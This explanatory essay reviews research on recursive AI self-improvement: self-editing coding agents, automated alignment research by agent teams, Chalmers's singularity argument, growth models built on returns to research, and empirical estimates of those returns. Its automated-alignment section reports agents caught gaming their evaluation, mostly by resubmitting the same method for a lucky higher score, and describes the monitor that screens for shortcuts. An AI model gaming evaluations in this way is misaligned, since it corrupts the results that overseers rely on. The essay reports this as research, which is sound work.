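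*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the Huxley machine's search but improved the evidence behind each edit. Earlier systems showed an agent the record of a single failure, which might have been a fluke. The Mendel machine can also show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, so it can look for a recurring weakness, or show it how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled a task they both attempted. In the second case, the agent works out what the other did better and adapts its own code. All this evidence comes from tests the system has already run.

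Both machines started from the same agent, powered by the same frozen Qwen model, and had the same budget of 24 self-edits and 200 task attempts.

| | SWE-bench sample | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Mendel machine's running time on eight H100 chips | 96 hours | 40 hours |

The samples contain about 60 tasks each, so the Mendel machine's lead on SWE-bench amounts to three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many times they could repeat the experiments. The lead on Polyglot is much larger, and it fell sharply when they removed either new kind of evidence.

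These scores come from the same samples the agents evolved on, so their results on unfamiliar tasks are more convincing. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the starting agent solved 16.7 percent. The agent that the Mendel machine had evolved on Polyglot solved 26.7 percent, while the Huxley machine's agent solved 13.3 percent, fewer than the starting agent. A harness that evolved with the small Qwen model also helped a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raising its score on the original SWE-bench sample from 45 to 75 percent. A laboratory could therefore save money by evolving a harness with a small model and then using it with its best one.

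Even with better evidence, a language model can make a poor edit, because it still has to diagnose the problem and write the change. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained mainly for coding may be worse at this than one that reasons well in general. Other systems guard against edits that only appear to help. AIDE², for example, keeps a rewrite only if it passes a hidden evaluation.

### Agents as alignment researchers

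A team at Anthropic and its fellows program tried something much closer to Drexler's route. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents try to fix bad behavior in other, smaller models. The researchers chose ten problems that already had benchmarks, such as deception, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's mistakes.

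Four agents first write a survey of earlier research. Then five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, work on one problem in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results from that method. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the benchmark's own questions as training data. Each agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores the result and posts it for the others. This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

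The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model behaves well in 60 percent of cases and training raises this to 80, the method scores one half. The agents have to improve the model's results on several benchmarks at once, and the system combines the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The system also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general ability.

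For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved behavior on a benchmark they had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

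The contest favored the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Since scores vary by chance, the highest of 150 is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, but take it as evidence that agents can produce many more promising methods than people can. In a separate test, agents given a researcher's idea to start from did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

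None of this made the agents better researchers. Claude Opus 4.8 did not change, and the models it improved were much too small to do the research in its place. The agents did build on each other's results, and in a single trial on one problem the team did worse without its shared forum.

A smaller experiment came closer to a loop. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65 percent on a test of the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 did train a successor capable of doing the same research, but the training was meant to improve the successor's behavior rather than its research ability.

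All these results depend on having a score to raise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even with good benchmarks, the monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on problems that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each test would take far longer than 30 minutes.

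### Did one round speed up the next?

A rising score doesn't show that an agent is getting better at improving itself. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model of their own system, an agent is a set of parts, some of them faulty, and it solves a task only if every part the task needs works. An editor that finds a real fault has the same chance of fixing it however good the agent has become. If an agent has 100 parts, 20 are faulty and each task needs five, the agent solves about 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of its tasks. After ten repairs it solves 59 percent, and after ten more it solves them all. The first ten repairs add 26 points and the next ten add 41, so the score would rise faster and faster even if repairs came at a steady rate.

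The model also has a ceiling, and so does every benchmark. An agent that already solves 93 percent of a benchmark's tasks can't raise its score by another 42 points, however skilled it is at rewriting itself, because only 7 points remain.

A proper test would give an old agent and its improved descendant the same program and budget, and compare how much each improves the program. Most of these studies measured something else. The comparison between the Mendel and Huxley machines shows which search method reaches a higher score with equal effort. AlphaEvolve's savings came from separate projects. The alignment experiments kept the researcher fixed and measured how much better its methods became.

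The Darwin machine's fixed-editor experiment partly tests whether improvements compound, and its result suggests that they do, if the difference in cost is set aside. They can compound only because the task and the self-editing are both programming, so an agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at rewriting its own code.

*Hyperagents* tests the idea more directly, using programs that can edit the part of themselves that makes the edits. The researchers first let these programs evolve on two tasks, predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and designing rewards for robots. They then used the programs to produce agents for a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved programs were still good at generating better agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, not the part that does the task.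 The programs had added a lasting memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions, which are useful for improving almost anything.

That is good evidence that agents can improve their ability to improve. It isn't yet evidence of acceleration, and *Hyperagents* describes self-accelerating progress as a long-term goal that its results don't establish. The language models, tasks and evaluation methods stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. To show acceleration, an experiment would have to follow several generations of improvers and find that the gain from each generation to the next keeps growing.

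## When would self-improvement turn into an explosion?

Self-improvement can continue forever without raising capability very much. Suppose an AI system designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. If the first system's capability is 1, the next four reach 1.10, 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199. Every system is more capable than its maker, but none ever passes 1.214, about 21 percent above the first.

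A self-improvement loop that keeps running therefore becomes an explosion only if the gains stay large enough and each round follows the last soon enough.

### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into an explicit argument about three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

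1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step also assumes that there is no "defeater", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban on the research, and an AI+ deciding that building a successor is against its interests. Defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity would make the conclusion almost empty, so Chalmers deliberately avoided that definition.

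The second premise assumes that AI will come from a method people can extend. Engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm, but someone who has made a perfect copy of a human brain can't make it more intelligent by copying it better. The explosion comes in the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

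Suppose people have an intelligence of 1 and the best machine they can design has 1.10. This machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. According to the thesis, its best design should therefore be at least 10 percent better than theirs, which gives at least 1.21. If the thesis keeps holding, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as a person.

The series that stops at 21 percent violates the thesis at its first step. Its first machine is also 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, but the best machine it can design has an intelligence of 1.155, only 5 percent more than the best its makers could design. Every machine in the series does as well as it can, so this isn't a defeater. Chalmers, who used the same shrinking percentages as an example, classed diminishing returns as a "structural obstacle" and thought they might be the most serious one.

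Chalmers still found the thesis plausible. He argued that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is weak evidence, because it compares two people at one moment in history and doesn't show that the 49th machine would find improvements as easily as the first. His better reply is that the thesis doesn't need to hold forever or for every kind of system. In the example, 49 generations of one kind of system are enough. He thought a lack of motivation was more likely to prevent an explosion than a failure of the thesis, and was later mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated on the thesis.

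A later critic, Thorstad (2022), focuses on growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but objects that an explosion requires extremely fast growth for a long time, which would take extraordinary evidence to establish. Intelligence that grew by 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows more than a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

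Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair, but Chalmers's conclusion requires much weaker assumptions than Bostrom's model. By Thorstad's own figures, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty, which is within the decades Chalmers allows. Chalmers expected the later steps to be quick because the machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain, but working out how long each step takes requires a model of growth over time, which his argument doesn't include.

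### The standard model

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a simple example. A fixed set of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers.

Suppose one researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes 2 papers to double the workforce the first time. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second needs 6 papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The second needs 3 papers and takes a month and a half, and the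 third takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of researchers also doubles each time. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

The returns to research, r, express this in one number: r is how many times the software level doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 0.63 in the first example and 1.7 in the second. Let S be the software level and R all the research effort so far, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start. The definition of r then gives

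S = R^r

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, better software means proportionally more research per month. With k as a constant, research effort accumulates at the rate

dR/dt = kS

To find how fast software improves, differentiate the first equation and insert the second:

dS/dt = r R^(r − 1) × dR/dt = rk R^(r − 1) S

Because R = S^(1/r), the factor R^(r − 1) equals S^(1 − 1/r). This gives the standard model:

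dS/dt = rk S^(2 − 1/r)

If the exponent is 1, software improves by a constant percentage each month. If the exponent is above 1, that percentage rises as software improves, and if it is below 1, the percentage falls. The exponent equals 1 when r = 1, so r = 1 is the threshold.

The same equations give the time each doubling takes. Doubling S requires 2^(1/r) times the research effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. The first doubling takes six months in every column of the table.

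| Month | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 18 | 4 | 8 | 68 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 10 | 1,780 |
| 24 | 5 | 16 | no finite value |

With r = 0.5, the exponent is zero and growth is linear. AI systems that do all their own research improve by the same amount every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes six months.

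With r = 2, the exponent is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. The doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 3 months, 2.1 months and so on. These times add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20.5 months, so the software level becomes infinite after about 20.5 months.

It would be a remarkable coincidence for r to be exactly 1. But Eth and Davidson point out that people might keep progress close to steady exponential growth by restricting research when it seems too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it seems too slow. Many countries did something similar with COVID-19, and for long periods each infected person infected about one other person.

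The equation assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but in practice some would duplicate each other's work. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in a 1995 theory of growth, from which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives a more general version of the model. In this version, λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, and r is λ divided by β. The threshold is still r = 1, but the date of the infinity changes. If doubling the workforce raises progress by only 41 percent (λ = 0.5), then with r = 2 each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last, and the infinity comes after about 38 months instead of 20.

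In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord also notes that a model of this kind describes an "efficiency explosion" if S measures only how efficiently AI systems run. A million copies of an ordinary researcher might never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would have. Eth and Davidson include greater ability in S by counting any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This keeps the equation simple but makes S hard to measure. Ord suggests treating the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their intelligence whenever that was more useful.

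### What the infinity means

In the r = 2 case, the twentieth doubling takes about six hours and the fortieth takes 21 seconds. In those 21 seconds, AI researchers would have to find, test and install improvements as large as all previous ones combined. The equation allows this because it leaves out how long experiments take. It also has no upper limit, although a fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, one of which must be the best. Eth and Davidson therefore expect r to fall as software approaches its limit and reach zero there. The date at which the equation reaches infinity is the latest date by which some factor it leaves out must have taken over.

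A famous forecast recently failed in this way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. That date has passed without this happening, and the curve did not account for people choosing to have fewer children.

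A model that fails at the end may still be accurate for most of what comes before. With r = 2, software improves a thousandfold (about ten doublings) in just under 20 months. The same improvement takes 60 months with r = 1 and about 500 years with r = 0.5. If the r = 2 curve held for those first ten doublings and then failed completely, the failure would matter much less than the thousandfold improvement.

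The date of the infinity is also less precise than the equation makes it look. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random times. In one of their examples, the software level starts out doubling every 4.5 months and r is about 1.4, which puts the infinity 17 months away in the smooth equation. If progress consists of many 1 percent improvements, nine-tenths of the random histories reach the infinity between 15.5 and 17.9 months, because early and late arrivals average out. If each improvement doubles the software level, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. The threshold stays at r = 1 in both cases.

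Some quantities can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes. If an agent goes from one mistake in a hundred hours to one in a thousand, and finally to none, this average becomes infinite, but the agent has only reached 100 percent reliability at its task. Ord warns that METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI model can complete, have a similar weakness. A model with an infinite time horizon would perform perfectly on that kind of task but could still be poor at learning or at having original ideas.

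### The time it takes to go round the loop

The standard model treats improvement as continuous, with each new idea instantly making every AI researcher better, but each round of a real feedback loop takes time. For example, when a microphone is 30 meters from its own loudspeaker, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because it has to travel through the air in each round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. In his examples for AI, an agent can redesign its harness in seconds, training a new model with better methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

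The generation time determines whether growth can become infinite. In the table, one system squares its capability every three months. Another adds only one unit of capability per round, but its first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before.

| Rounds completed | Squares its capability every three months | Adds one unit in ever shorter rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
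| 1 | 4, at month 3 | 2, at month 12 |
| 2 | 16, at month 6 | 3, at month 18 |
| 3 | 256, at month 9 | 4, at month 21 |
| 4 | 65,536, at month 12 | 5, at month 22.5 |
| 10 | a number with 309 digits, at month 30 | 11, just before month 24 |
| Infinitely many | never | infinite, at month 24 |

The first system soon outgrows every exponential curve, but it never reaches infinity, because it completes only a finite number of rounds before any given date and each round adds a finite amount. The second system reaches infinity because it completes an unlimited number of rounds in two years.

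Ord proves that growth in such steps becomes infinite at a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Generation times can shrink toward zero too slowly to meet the first condition. If generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time is infinite, so growth can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain from each generation.

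The 21 percent series fails the second condition. Even if its machines went through infinitely many rounds of building their successors, each round shorter than the last, capability would never exceed 1.214.

Forecasters often measure doubling times, which can be misleading here. The system that squares its capability doubles it once in the first round, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Its average doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then to three weeks, then to a week and a half, and keeps halving. Someone who watched only this number might expect capability to become infinite within a finite time, but it doesn't, because each round still takes three months. Liu and colleagues also warn that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

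A delay has the same effect in the standard model. Li and colleagues prove that if improvements take any fixed time to reach the AI researchers, the software level never becomes infinite, however large r is. With r = 2 and a delay of three months, the software level eventually roughly squares every three months, as in the middle column of the table. Without a delay, growth that outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite requires a rather special equation, such as one in which S grows at a rate proportional to S × log S. Ord argues that once rounds take a minimum time, this is the normal kind of faster-than-exponential growth.

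Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, completed 80 rounds in about two weeks, but it rewrote only the harness around a fixed model. Training runs for the most advanced models can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, though better methods might shorten them.

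This argument is a reason to doubt a literal singularity, but a much weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. The system that squared its capability was more than 30,000 times as capable after one year, when the system whose capability was heading for infinity had only just completed its first round.

### Acceleration, starting speed, duration and ceiling

People who disagree about an intelligence explosion are often answering different questions, such as whether growth accelerates, how fast it starts, how long it lasts or where it stops. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

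In the standard model, growth accelerates if r is above 1, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises. Thorstad points out that exponential growth accelerates only in the weaker sense that it adds more each year. But even this stronger acceleration may be too gentle to count as an explosion. If r is 1.1 and the first doubling takes two years, software improves 55-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold if every doubling took two years. The same equation reaches infinity after about 33 years, so growth heading for a mathematical singularity can look unremarkable for a long time.

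Whether progress accelerates can also depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of roughly ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every five years improves steadily on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord shows that changing the scale cannot create or remove an infinity as easily, because if a quantity grows without limit as a certain date approaches, so does its logarithm.

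Even with an agreed scale, acceleration may be hard to detect in time. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer, who knows far more than a real one would. This observer sees every improvement, knows the initial pace, and only has to decide whether research is speeding up by a known amount or continuing steadily. If each improvement raises the software level by 1 percent, the observer needs 6.6 months on average to decide with a 5 percent risk of error, which leaves about ten months before growth becomes infinite in their model. If each improvement doubles the software level, the decision takes 17 months on average and leaves less than two. Ord adds that a limited stretch of data can't settle whether growth will become infinite, because a process that looks slow now may accelerate later, and one that looks fast may slow down.

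The starting speed depends on the number, skill and speed of the AI researchers a company can run when they take over the work. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes only three days. Growth slows from then on, but software still doubles about 30 times in the first year. They put the current pace at roughly six doublings a year, so the first year would bring about five years of progress at today's pace. The second year would bring about a year and a half of progress, and the third about one year. Many people would call the first year an explosion, even though growth was already slowing and progress later fizzled.

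A process can also be fast without accelerating. Ord imagines AI systems that make research ten times as fast but never speed it up further. They would produce a decade of progress every year, and society would have a tenth of the time to deal with each new danger.

Chan and colleagues stress that acceleration lasts only as long as r stays above 1, and they regard both the size and the duration of any speed-up as uncertain. Duration matters because the time saved grows with each doubling. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, three doublings take 13 months, five months less than at a steady pace. If acceleration ended there, people might remember it only as a year of unusually fast AI progress. Ten doublings take just under 20 months, which saves more than three years.

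Acceleration could also end because rounds can't get shorter. Suppose each round improves capability by 10 percent. With rounds of three months, capability grows by 46 percent a year. If AI systems gradually take over the work and cut each round to a week, capability grows 142-fold a year, although the gain per round hasn't changed. If a week is the minimum, growth then stays exponential at that rate. Ord expects roughly this sequence: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration while the rounds get shorter, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a slowdown as capability approaches a limit.

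People could also end the acceleration by choice. Li and colleagues calculate what would happen if a growing share of AI researchers moved to other work, such as safety. With r at about 1.4, growth would stay exponential if 47 percent of them had moved by the time software was ten times as good as today's, and 85 percent by the time it was a thousand times as good. Moving a constant share would only delay the infinity. In Chalmers's terms this would be a defeater, since the AI systems could build better successors faster but people would have given them other work.

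How far an explosion goes depends on limits that may be unrelated to its speed. Two explosions could start at the same speed and have the same r, yet one could end at ten times human ability and the other at a million times. Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some things, and couldn't predict a chaotic system such as the weather far ahead. Neural networks or silicon chips might reach their own limits well below that level. Training data could be another limit, because much of what people know has never been written down. AI systems might then become superb at mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but remain mediocre at work that nobody knows how to score.

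## Do returns to AI research diminish too fast for an explosion?

In the standard model, software progress can speed up by itself only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. No AI system yet does all the research on its own successor, so estimates of r come from fields where people did the research. These estimates range from about 0.3 for the US economy to 5 or more for computer chips.

### How to estimate r

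Researchers can estimate r by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled over some period by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled over the same period. Eth and Davidson did this for computer algorithms of every kind. Over several decades, the median type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year at solving very large problems. They had no direct measure of research effort, so they used three rough substitutes from the United States. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs grew about 12-fold, master's degrees in computer science 20-fold and bachelor's degrees 25-fold, or about 7 percent a year.

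Efficiency growing at 28 percent a year doubles every 2.8 years, and effort growing at 7 percent a year doubles every 10.2 years, so efficiency doubles about 3.6 times for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson approximate this by dividing 28 by 7 to get 4, which is close enough for figures this rough.

Jobs and degrees reflect the work done each year, but r depends on all the work done so far. This difference hardly matters if effort has grown steadily for a long time, because the running total then grows by the same percentage as the yearly amount. The choice of the median matters much more. Close to half of the types of algorithm barely improved, so a few more of these in the sample would have put the median, and therefore r, near zero. Eth and Davidson themselves advise being especially cautious about this estimate.

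### Moore's law and diminishing returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the main evidence that research gets harder. It compares research effort with results in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. As Thorstad recounts, the industry kept this up from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing the labor and money it spent on research. By the end, a given amount of research produced one-eighteenth as much progress as it had at the start.

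That steep decline still implies a high r. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes 21.5 doublings, while an eighteenfold increase in effort is only 4.2 doublings, so r was about 5. Each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. In the standard model, growth slows only if that increase exceeds 100 percent. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, but warn that both may be too high because chips also got cheaper through practice and larger factories.

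Falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion, because it shows only that r is finite, not that r is below 1.

Research returns seem to diminish much faster in other parts of the economy. Thorstad notes that, after adjusting for inflation, companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation, it got 0.25. With r at 0.32, each doubling takes almost nine times as much work as the last, so progress would slow almost at once even if AI systems did all the research. The prospect of an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether returns to AI software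 research are closer to those for chips or those for the whole economy.

### Estimates for software

Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI. The last column is calculated from r, and a value below 2 means that progress speeds up.

| Field | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
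| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Researchers publishing | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | Researchers publishing | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | Researchers publishing | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| Satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all be true) | Researchers publishing | 3.5 | 1.2 times |
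| Algorithms in general | Jobs and degrees | about 4 | 1.2 times |

The chess estimate uses the best data. Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimate how many rating points each new version gains. Epoch AI converted these points into the extra computing time that would have given the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one in eight chance that r is above 1.

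For the next four fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years, so each estimate rests on a single data point. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess numbers because chess has the best data, and concludes that there is no strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. Eth and Davidson prefer image recognition because, unlike the chess algorithms in the study, it uses deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Both preferences are reasonable, because image recognition is the most relevant field in the table but has poor data.

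Even the image recognition estimate is imperfect, because it concerns the compute needed to train a system, while the standard model depends on how many AI researchers a company can run. Eth and Davidson reply that training efficiency and running efficiency improve at similar rates. In one OpenAI study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

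Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upward. Better training algorithms are only part of software progress, because developers also improve finished models through further training, better instructions and tools. Anthropic informally estimated in 2024 that these later improvements were equivalent to tripling training compute each year, while better training algorithms were equivalent to multiplying it by 2.8. If so, counting both roughly doubles the rate of progress. Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high for this reason, and perhaps twice as high again because new models can do things that older ones could not have done with any amount of compute. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

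The adjustments are less certain than the original estimates. An estimate that includes the gains from improving finished models also has to include the work that produced those gains. Few people did this kind of work on language models ten years ago, so the number doing it has probably grown faster than the number of AI researchers overall, which would cancel part of the increase in r.

Eth and Davidson also argue that software still has plenty of room to improve. By a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶, so training could become about a hundred times as efficient before it matched a brain. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the brain should be the limit. Because r falls as software approaches its limit, r is more likely to still be above 1 when AI systems take over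 the research if they do so sooner.

### Newer estimates

Later estimates mostly lie closer to 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models in two ways. One measures effort by the number of published papers, and its central estimate is higher than those for image recognition or reinforcement learning.

For the second estimate, they looked inside one company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times, while the efficiency of training language models doubled about 1.6 times a year across the field. They estimated that compute takes about two-thirds of the money spent on research, and weighted the two inputs accordingly:

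(2/3 × 1.9) + (1/3 × 1.2) = about 1.7 doublings of effort a year

Dividing 1.6 by 1.7 gives an r of about 0.94, slightly below the threshold of 1. Changing only the measure of effort moved the estimate for language models across that threshold.

Like Ord, Tadepalli doubts that any number of ordinary researchers could replace an exceptional one such as Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore splits r into two numbers, one for progress in efficiency and one for progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

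In this model, both kinds of progress need returns above 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow down all the others. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

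The capability estimate combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. If an AI system can handle tasks twice as long as before, the share of tasks still beyond it shrinks by an amount that depends on how many very long tasks there are. The efficiency estimate comes mostly from earlier studies. Tadepalli then ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible range of each input, and 49 percent of the runs produced an explosion.

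That figure is close to 50 percent because the rate of efficiency progress is so uncertain. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than learning all the other inputs together.

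In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They measure capability in points on an index of AI models. By their calculation, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. The gain has been about 9 percent a point since coding agents appeared, and is rising, according to a rough estimate based on how much faster engineers report working. This shortfall doesn't contradict an r above 1, because r describes what happens once AI does all the research.

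The newer work weakens the case that r is well above 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess was 1 to 4. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is at the bottom of that range, and its interval extends well below 1. The two estimates can't be compared exactly, because Eth and Davidson included new capabilities in r. They also aren't fully independent, because both draw on some of the same studies of AI progress.

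### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad considers the long, fast growth of an intelligence explosion implausible at the outset, so he places the burden of proof on those who predict one. He demands extraordinary evidence and thinks a few suggestive considerations are not enough.

He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and take any bait, but the remaining fish are deeper and shrewder. Better fishers don't change this, so replacing human researchers with AI systems won't either. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large as it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

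This is true, but the workforce compounds too. Suppose r is 1.4, as in image recognition, and AI systems do all the research. After ten doublings, the next one takes 141 times as much work as the first did, but there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers, so it takes about one-seventh of the time. If r is 0.8, as in chess, the next doubling takes about 5,800 times as much work, so the same number of researchers need almost six times as long. Diminishing returns slow progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for them, and the fishing comparison doesn't show whether it will.

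The comparison is a better argument against expecting high returns to last, though even here the record is mixed. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times with r near 5, and the efficiency of image recognition doubled about 13 times between 2012 and 2022. Both exceed the ten doublings that AI software would need for a thousandfold improvement. But those ten would start from today's software, after researchers have found many of the easy improvements. Thorstad also points out that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has.

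Thorstad makes two further criticisms of Chalmers's comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Both criticisms are fair, but estimates of r avoid them by measuring how much the software improved over a period of years, without ranking the intelligence of the people who improved it.

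His criticism of Bostrom concerns this formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

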